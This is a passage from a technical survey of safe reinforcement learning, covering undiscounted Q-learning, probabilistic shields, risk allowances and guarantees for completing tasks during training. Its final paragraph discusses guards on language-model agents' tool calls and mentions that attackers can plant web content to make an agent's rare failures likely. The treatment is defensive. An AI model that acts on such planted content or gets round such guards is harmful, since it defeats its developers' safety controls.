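In 2025, Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani gave a different kind of guarantee for LTL with an algorithm that is regret-free. Regret is the total amount by which a learner's policies have so far fallen short of the best policy, and in a regret-free algorithm the average shortfall per episode goes to 0. As Palasamudram and colleagues point out, this permits infinitely many bad policies. For example, a learner that fails only in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on never stops failing, but its average shortfall goes to 0 because it fails only 1,000 times in the first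 million episodes. Low regret is a sensible aim if every training episode matters, as it does for a robot that learns while it works, but it is less useful to someone who wants to pick one policy and deploy it.

### Q-learning without a discount factor

The staged algorithm stores an estimate for every combination of state, action and next state. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, show that ordinary Q-learning can converge without these estimates. Their algorithm, Quasar, fixes the value of the target at 1 and of every other final state at 0, and uses no discount factor. Its one assumption is that no end component exists outside the final states, so every run eventually ends.

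The usual convergence proof relies on discounting, because each Bellman update shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ. Without a discount factor this fails. Chang and Bansal instead divide the error in each state s by T(s), the longest expected time until the run ends under any policy. A step uses up one unit of that time, so the average of T over the next states is at most T(s) − 1. Measured this way, each update multiplies the error by at most

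β = 1 − 1/T_max,

where T_max is the largest T(s). If a run can last 100 steps on average, β is 0.99 and plays the part of a discount factor of 0.99. The learner doesn't have to know it. Random sampling adds noise, but the noise averages out if the learner keeps trying every action and shrinks its step sizes at a suitable rate. With probability 1, the greedy policy is eventually optimal.

The parcel corridor violates the assumption because the robot can drive between cells 1 and 2 forever before it fetches the parcel. Suppose in its first training run it drives left, comes back, fetches the parcel and delivers it. If the learner works backwards through the run and each first update overwrites the old estimate, every action in the run gets the value 1. Later slides lower the value of driving right from cell 2 towards 0.9. But the values of driving left from cell 2 and right from cell 1 depend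 on each other, so both stay at 1, and a robot following the greedy policy drives back and forth between the two cells and never fetches the parcel.

Merging the end components fixes this, but requires knowing where they are. Three of the nine benchmark models had end components, and Chang and Bansal merged them before training. In an unknown environment, a learner would have to find them from samples, which brings back the problem of unseen transitions. Chang and Bansal name arbitrary MDPs as the most pressing next step.

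In the tests, the variant that replays each run backwards converged on all nine models. The staged algorithm brought its error at the starting state below 0.01 and kept it there on only two. It needed 28 million and 930 million samples on those models, while Quasar needed 5 and 7. These figures overstate Quasar's advantage because the best success probability is 1 on six of the models, and the backward replay sets its estimate to 1 after the first success, as it would even if the true value were 0.9. The two models with values near one half are a better test, and Quasar needed about 10,000 and 10 million samples on them. The comparison also ignores that the staged algorithm returns an upper and a lower bound, while Quasar returns a single number with no indication of its error.

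The order of the updates was crucial. On a model where the target is 76 steps away, the error was still 1 after 280 million samples without backward replay, but 0 after 215 with it.

### How much the worst case matters

The impossibility theorem may depend on contrived environments. Alur and colleagues observe that existing algorithms work well in practice, even with continuous states, and suggest that realistic MDPs may have additional structure that makes learning possible. The benchmark results are consistent with this, since the algorithms found optimal policies much sooner than any bound required. The lever problem is also hard only for a robot with unlimited time. A robot that will pull a lever only a thousand times has almost no chance of opening the door anyway, so it loses almost nothing by choosing wrongly.

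Yang and colleagues take the opposite view for applications such as traffic control and autonomous vehicles, where they call the lack of a guarantee unacceptable. In such systems, the rare events are the ones that matter. If 10,000 robots each make 1,000 moves a day, a fault with a one-in-a-million chance per move occurs about ten times a day. Benchmarks provide little evidence about such faults, because their designers chose the probabilities and rarely included an event that a learner would be likely to miss.

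Much of the disagreement depends on how often the agent will take an action after training compared with how often it tried the action before. After N tries without a fault, we can be 95% confident that the fault has a probability below about 3/N. Over M later uses, the risk is then at most about 3M/N. After 100,000 tries without a fault, the risk is at most about 3% for a robot that will take the action another 1,000 times, but there is no useful bound for a fleet that will take it a million times.

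## Can the agent be kept safe while it is still learning?

A learner can measure a danger only by encountering it. The 18,400 drives needed to estimate the slide probability would put the parcel robot on the wet floor about 1,840 times. This is harmless in a simulator, but a physical robot needs protection starting with its first episode, long before it has a good policy. The usual protection is a shield, a component that removes dangerous actions before the agent can take them.

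### Removing every dangerous action

The first shields for learning agents, which Alshiekh and others introduced in 2018, treat safety as a game. The agent picks an action and an opponent picks any of its possible outcomes, so probabilities play no part. The rule has to be a safety formula, so breaking it means entering a failed state of the product MDP. The designer solves the game by elimination:

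1. Start with all product states in which the agent hasn't yet broken the rule.
2. Delete every state where each action has at least one outcome outside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

In the states that remain, the shield allows exactly the actions whose possible outcomes are all in the set. Every remaining state has at least one such action, because step 2 deleted the states that had none. An agent that starts in the set therefore never breaks the rule, even if its policy is still random. The shield also blocks no more than necessary, since every blocked action could lead to a state from which no policy is certain to stay safe.

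Under the rule "never touch the wet floor", the elimination keeps cells 1 to 3 of the corridor. The shield blocks driving right from cells 2 and 3, so the robot never fetches the parcel, just as under GenZ-LTL's hard constraint. If every move had a one-in-a-million chance of ending on the wet floor, the elimination would delete every cell and leave the robot no action.

### Why a limit on each step is not enough

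When outcomes are random, the designer usually has to accept some risk, and the shield has to keep the total risk within a limit. Limiting the risk of each action separately can still leave the total high. If each action has a 1% risk of breaking the rule, the chance of breaking it at least once in 100 actions is 63%.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that a shield may need to remember what the agent has already done. In the paper's example, a run has three steps, and the last carries an unavoidable 10% risk. At each of the first two steps, the agent can choose between a safe action and one with a 10% risk. One risky action brings the total risk to 19%, and two bring it to 27.1%. If the limit is 20%, the agent may take either risky action but not both.

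The δ-shield, a common type of probabilistic shield, can't enforce this. It blocks any action that raises the lowest achievable risk from the current state by more than a set factor. The factor is the same at both steps, so the shield allows both risky actions or neither.

### Making the allowance part of the state

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem by adding a number q to the state, the risk that the agent may still take. A run starts with q equal to the overall limit p. At each step, the agent picks an action, or a distribution over actions, and also picks an allowance for every possible next state. The shield imposes two conditions:

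- The average of the next allowances, weighted by the transition probabilities, is at most q.
- No state gets an allowance below the lowest achievable risk from that state.

An unsafe state has risk 1, so its allowance must be 1. Suppose the parcel robot may touch the wet floor in at most 10% of runs. Driving right from cell 2 leads to the wet floor with probability 0.1, which uses up the whole allowance (0.1 × 1 = 0.1). Cell 3 therefore gets an allowance of 0, so the robot can take only safe moves from there. It drives left twice and delivers the parcel.

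If the limit is 5%, the robot can't always drive right, but it can toss a fair coin and drive right on heads. It then delivers the parcel with probability 0.45, which is the best any policy can achieve at that level of risk.

The allowance meets the conditions for a supermartingale certificate, so the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most the allowance's starting value, p. Designers normally look for a certificate after training, for one fixed policy. Here every policy comes with its own certificate, so the bound holds even for an untrained neural network.

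The shield also allows every safe policy. If a policy's total risk is at most p, the agent can satisfy both conditions by setting each allowance to that policy's risk from the next state. The best policy within the shield is therefore the best safe policy, which a linear program for the constrained MDP would also find. The shield's advantage is that any learning algorithm can search for this policy while staying within the risk limit.

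To compute the lowest achievable risks, the designer needs the transition probabilities that matter for safety. Ordinary value iteration would underestimate these risks, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the upper estimate from bounded value iteration. As this estimate gets tighter, the best reward within the shield approaches the true optimum if some policy has a risk strictly below p.

The experiments added the shield to the standard algorithm PPO and compared the result with PPO alone and with two algorithms for constrained learning, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. In one task, an agent crosses a 20-by-20 grid with lava, where 4% of moves go in a wrong direction and the probability of falling in must not exceed 1%. In another, the agent collects coins in a Pacman maze and avoids a ghost. The shield for Pacman ignores the coins, which leaves just over 100,000 states. The shielded agent stayed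 within its limit throughout training in every task, and on the grids it reached the highest possible reward or close to it. It learned the lava tasks much more slowly than plain PPO, which took a direct route to the goal that was too risky. The two constrained algorithms earned far less reward. Even with a limit of 50%, they did not converge within a million steps on either lava task.

A limit on the risk in each episode doesn't limit the total harm during training. Training on the lava grid took 200,000 steps in episodes of at most 600 steps, so there were at least 333 episodes. A 1% limit therefore allows more than three falls on average. The agent can also distribute its allowance very unevenly. If it reaches some state with probability 0.1, it may give that state an allowance of 1 and every other state 0. The shield then permits any action in that state, including deliberately driving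 into the lava.

### What a shield cannot know about other runs

Heck and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to contradict this result. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a five-state MDP in which no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged.

Suppose a fair coin sends a robot into the left or the right room, and each room offers a safe action and an unsafe one that always breaks the rule. The robot may break the rule with a probability of at most 50%. A policy that takes the unsafe action in only one of the rooms meets this limit, whichever room it is. A shield that leaves all such policies unchanged has to allow the unsafe action in both rooms, so it also allows a policy that takes it in both and always breaks the rule.

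The two results are compatible because their shields have different information. An agent with an allowance has to commit before the coin lands, for example to an allowance of 1 in the left room and 0 in the right. The shields that Heck and colleagues study receive only the run so far and the agent's proposed action, so they must rely on an assumption about what the agent would have done in the other room.

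| Shield | Assumption about other branches | Guarantees the limit | Leaves all safe policies unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | The agent acts as safely as possible | No | Yes |
| Pessimistic | The agent acts as dangerously as possible | Yes | No |
| Saturated | The agent takes only risks the shield has already accepted | Yes | No, but it can't allow any further policy without breaking the limit |

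With two rooms, the optimistic shield allows the reckless action in both, because each room on its own carries a risk of only 50%. The pessimistic shield allows it in neither. A saturated shield can, for example, allow it in one room and block it in the other.

Saturated shields exist for every MDP, but the proof doesn't show how to build one. Heck and colleagues approximate one incrementally. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through a log of the actions the agent tried to take. For each entry, they compute the highest risk of any policy the shield would allow with that entry added, and they add the entry only if this risk stays within the limit. The order matters, because adding an early entry can prevent a more useful one from being added later.

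The shield can also grow during training, as long as it changes only between episodes. If it changed during an episode, it could allow a robot to act recklessly in the left room because the allowed risk had not yet been used. In another episode, it could allow the same robot to act recklessly in the right room, and the policy as a whole would always break the rule.

One of the tests used a drone that has to make deliveries without crashing. The agent ignored safety, and the limit was 20%:

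| Shield | Probability of violation | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Classical | 0% | 20.7% |
| δ-shield | 24.0% | 100% |
| Built from logs, without memory | 5.4% | 23.9% |
| Built during training | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built from logs, with memory | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The δ-shield (a version that limits the increase in risk instead of the factor) had no effect here, and in many other tests it behaved exactly like the classical shield. The pessimistic shield was about as restrictive as the classical one. The step-by-step method works best when the agent repeats itself. For a drone that acted at random, the shields with memory were barely more permissive than the classical shield.

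### Shields for a range of probabilities

A shield that treats estimated transition probabilities as exact can fail. In ten drives from cell 2, there is a 35% chance that the robot never slides. If it never does, the estimated slide probability is 0, and the shield treats the move as risk-free.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) keeps the allowance but uses an interval for each probability. The average of the next allowances must stay within q even for the worst probabilities in the intervals. If the robot's probability of sliding is known to be between 0.09 and 0.11 and its limit is 0.1, it can't always drive right, because 0.11 would exceed the limit. It can drive right with probability 0.1 / 0.11, or about 0.91, and forgoes the remaining trips until it has better data.

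The intervals come from PAC estimation, so the safety guarantee holds with a chosen confidence, which was 95% in the experiments. The learner must also know which transitions are possible, or have a lower bound on the minimum transition probability, to rule out outcomes it has not seen.

With too few samples, it may be impossible to build a shield. If even the safest policy has a worst-case risk of 15% and the limit is 10%, the designer has to collect more data before training can start. This happened in a slippery version of Pacman. In the experiments, shields built from plain estimates often exceeded the limit at small and moderate sample sizes, while the robust shields stayed within it and earned more reward as the data grew. Each measurement of safety used only 15 episodes, so for small risks the theorem is much stronger evidence than the tests.

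The shield protects the agent while it learns a policy, but nothing protects it while it collects the data needed to estimate the probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collect these data in a simulator, sampling every action in every state up to 20,000 times each.

### Learning the shield and the policy together

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent without such a simulator. The agent knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, and every mistake during data collection counts. It trains with Q-learning and records what happens. After every 1,000 episodes, the program updates its intervals for the transition probabilities and computes a new shield. The shield allows an action if the agent can still keep its risk over the next 100 steps to at most 5% in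 the worst case.

At the start there are no data, so almost every action looks too dangerous. The shield then falls back on allowing all actions within one percentage point of the one that looks safest. In most tests, it relied mainly on this fallback until the first update, so the 5% limit had little effect while the agent had the least data.

A cautious shield's errors can also persist, because when it blocks a safe but unfamiliar action, the agent never collects the data that would show the action to be safe. At each step, the agent therefore ignores the shield with 5% probability and picks at random from all actions. Over 100 steps, the probability that it does so at least once is 99.4%. When the researchers limited exploration to actions the shield allowed, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments.

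How far the shield looks ahead can determine whether it prevents failures. In one environment, the agent chooses between two roads, each 100 steps long. One is safe, and the other gives a higher reward but is dangerous. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the dangerous road, and the final policy failed in 40.1% of runs, as often as without a shield. With a lookahead of 100 steps, it took the safe road and never failed.

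A shield based on worst-case estimates isn't always the safest choice. In a task where one aircraft has to avoid another, the final policy failed in 8.3% of runs, above the 5% limit. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent first finds an imperfect route and gathers data on it. The intervals for this route become narrow, so it looks safer than routes the agent has hardly tried, and the shield keeps the agent on it.

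### Completing a task in every episode

Shields usually enforce bans, but an agent may also have to complete a task while it learns something else. *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya, 2021) describes a drone that has to pick up a parcel, deliver it and return to base within 62 steps. Its reward comes instead from flying over areas worth monitoring. The drone should complete the delivery with probability at least 0.7 in every episode, including the first.

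The drone can take a detour only if it has enough time left. The method therefore uses a product with time, whose states consist of an environment state, an automaton state and the current step. The drone doesn't know the transition probabilities, but it does know which transitions are possible and which of them have a probability of at least 1 − ε.

This is enough for a lower bound. Let d be the number of likely transitions that separate the current state from completion of the task, and k the number of steps left. If the drone heads for completion, each step reduces d by one with probability at least 1 − ε. The method assumes that a mishap increases d by at most one, so each mishap costs two steps, and the drone can afford m = ⌊(k − d)/2⌋ of them. It therefore succeeds with probability at least

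Σ C(k, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(k−i), summed from i = 0 to m,

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to place i mishaps among k steps. With ten steps left and ε = 0.1, this is 0.93 for d = 6, 0.74 for d = 8 and 0.35 for d = 10.

Before training, the algorithm removes every action that could lead to a state where the bound is below 0.7. The drone explores freely among the remaining actions. If none remain, it moves toward completing the task.

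Aksaray and colleagues tested this on an 8-by-8 grid where each move works with probability 0.9. The drone completed the delivery in 341,060 of 400,000 episodes, or 85.3%. With ordinary Q-learning and a reward for the delivery, the drone completed it in 35.8% of episodes, because it failed so often early on.

They also state a theorem that the probability never falls below the threshold, but its proof has a gap, because the drone may start exploring again after a lucky stretch. Suppose a robot on a line is eight steps from completion and has ten steps left, and each move goes the wrong way with probability 0.1. The bound is 0.74, so with a threshold of 0.7 the theorem guarantees a probability of at least 0.7. If the first six moves succeed, the robot has four steps left for a distance of two. The algorithm then lets it move away, since the bound would still be 0.73. A robot that always moves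 away when allowed completes the task with a probability of only about 0.63, because the extra exploration lowers its chance of success after lucky runs without raising it after unlucky ones.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Probabilistic Spatio-Temporal Constraints with Time Windows* (Lin, Koochakzadeh and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by having the agent, once it starts heading for completion, continue until it completes the task or misses the deadline. The paper also replaces the formula with a recursion that needs only an upper and a lower limit for each transition probability. The recursion starts at the deadline, where a state has value 1 if the task is complete and 0 if it isn't. It then works backwards, computing each action's success probability under the worst transition probabilities within the limits and choosing the best action. This method also covers tasks such as staying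 in a region throughout a period, and it enforces the deadline of each subtask, whereas the 2021 method enforces only the total time.

The commitment can greatly reduce the reward. In one test, a robot had to reach its pick-up point within 8 steps, so it had to start heading there at step 4. It then had to keep working toward completion through all the remaining subtasks, so it never visited the most rewarding area. Lin and colleagues therefore divide the task into stages and give each its own threshold. For four stages and an overall threshold of 0.9, each stage needs a threshold of 0.9^(1/4), or about 0.974. The robot can explore again after each stage, and in the test it found the most rewarding area.

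The product with time is large because each pair of environment state and automaton state appears once for every step. Lin, Yüksel and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching*, avoid this product by using two policies, one that only tries to complete the task and one that only learns to collect reward. Before each episode, the agent chooses at random which one to follow. At first it always follows the task policy, then it estimates how often that policy succeeds and adjusts the odds. If the task policy succeeds 95% of the time and the reward policy never completes the task, a threshold of 0.7 requires the task policy in about 74% of episodes. The threshold then holds on average over the random choice, with high confidence, but the agent ignores the delivery in the other 26% of episodes.

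### What the protection costs

Even an exact shield can greatly reduce reward. In one environment that Brorholt and colleagues tested, an agent collects rewards near a gravity well. Without a shield, the final policy earned 30.4 on average and broke the safety rule in 99.2% of runs. With a shield that knew the true probabilities, it earned 19.9 and broke the rule in 4.5% of runs. With the adaptive shield, it earned 8.3 and broke the rule in 3.9% of runs. Most of the drop from 30.4 to 19.9 comes from enforcing safety, and the further drop to 8.3 comes from not knowing the probabilities.

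Checking actions takes modest computation for small models. In tests by Heck and colleagues, a classical shield checked between 2,200 and 2,900 actions per second, and the shield built during training checked between 700 and 1,800. The model is a larger obstacle because all these shields need a finite set of states that captures everything relevant to safety.

A wrong model undermines the guarantee without any visible sign. If the parcel robot slides with probability 0.2 but the shield's model uses 0.1, the robot can stay within its allowance at every step and still end up on the wet floor in 20% of runs. The betting monitor of Giacobbe and colleagues could detect the difference, but only after enough slides.

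Agents based on language models usually have no such model of their environment. Developers can still enforce temporal rules on the agent's tool calls, such as "never delete a file before backing it up" or "after reading a confidential document, send nothing outside the company". A program turns each proposed call into a label, an automaton follows the sequence of labels, and a guard blocks any call that would break the rule. This works like a classical shield and needs no probabilities, as long as the labels are correct and refusing a call is always safe. A limit such as "break the rule in at most 1% of runs" is much harder to enforce. The state would have to include the whole conversation and the condition of every outside system, so the same state almost never occurs twice and the agent can't estimate probabilities by counting. A coarser description makes counting possible, but it groups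 situations with very different risks into one state. The frequencies also change with every new version of the language model, and an attacker who writes a web page for the agent to read can choose input that makes a rare failure likely.
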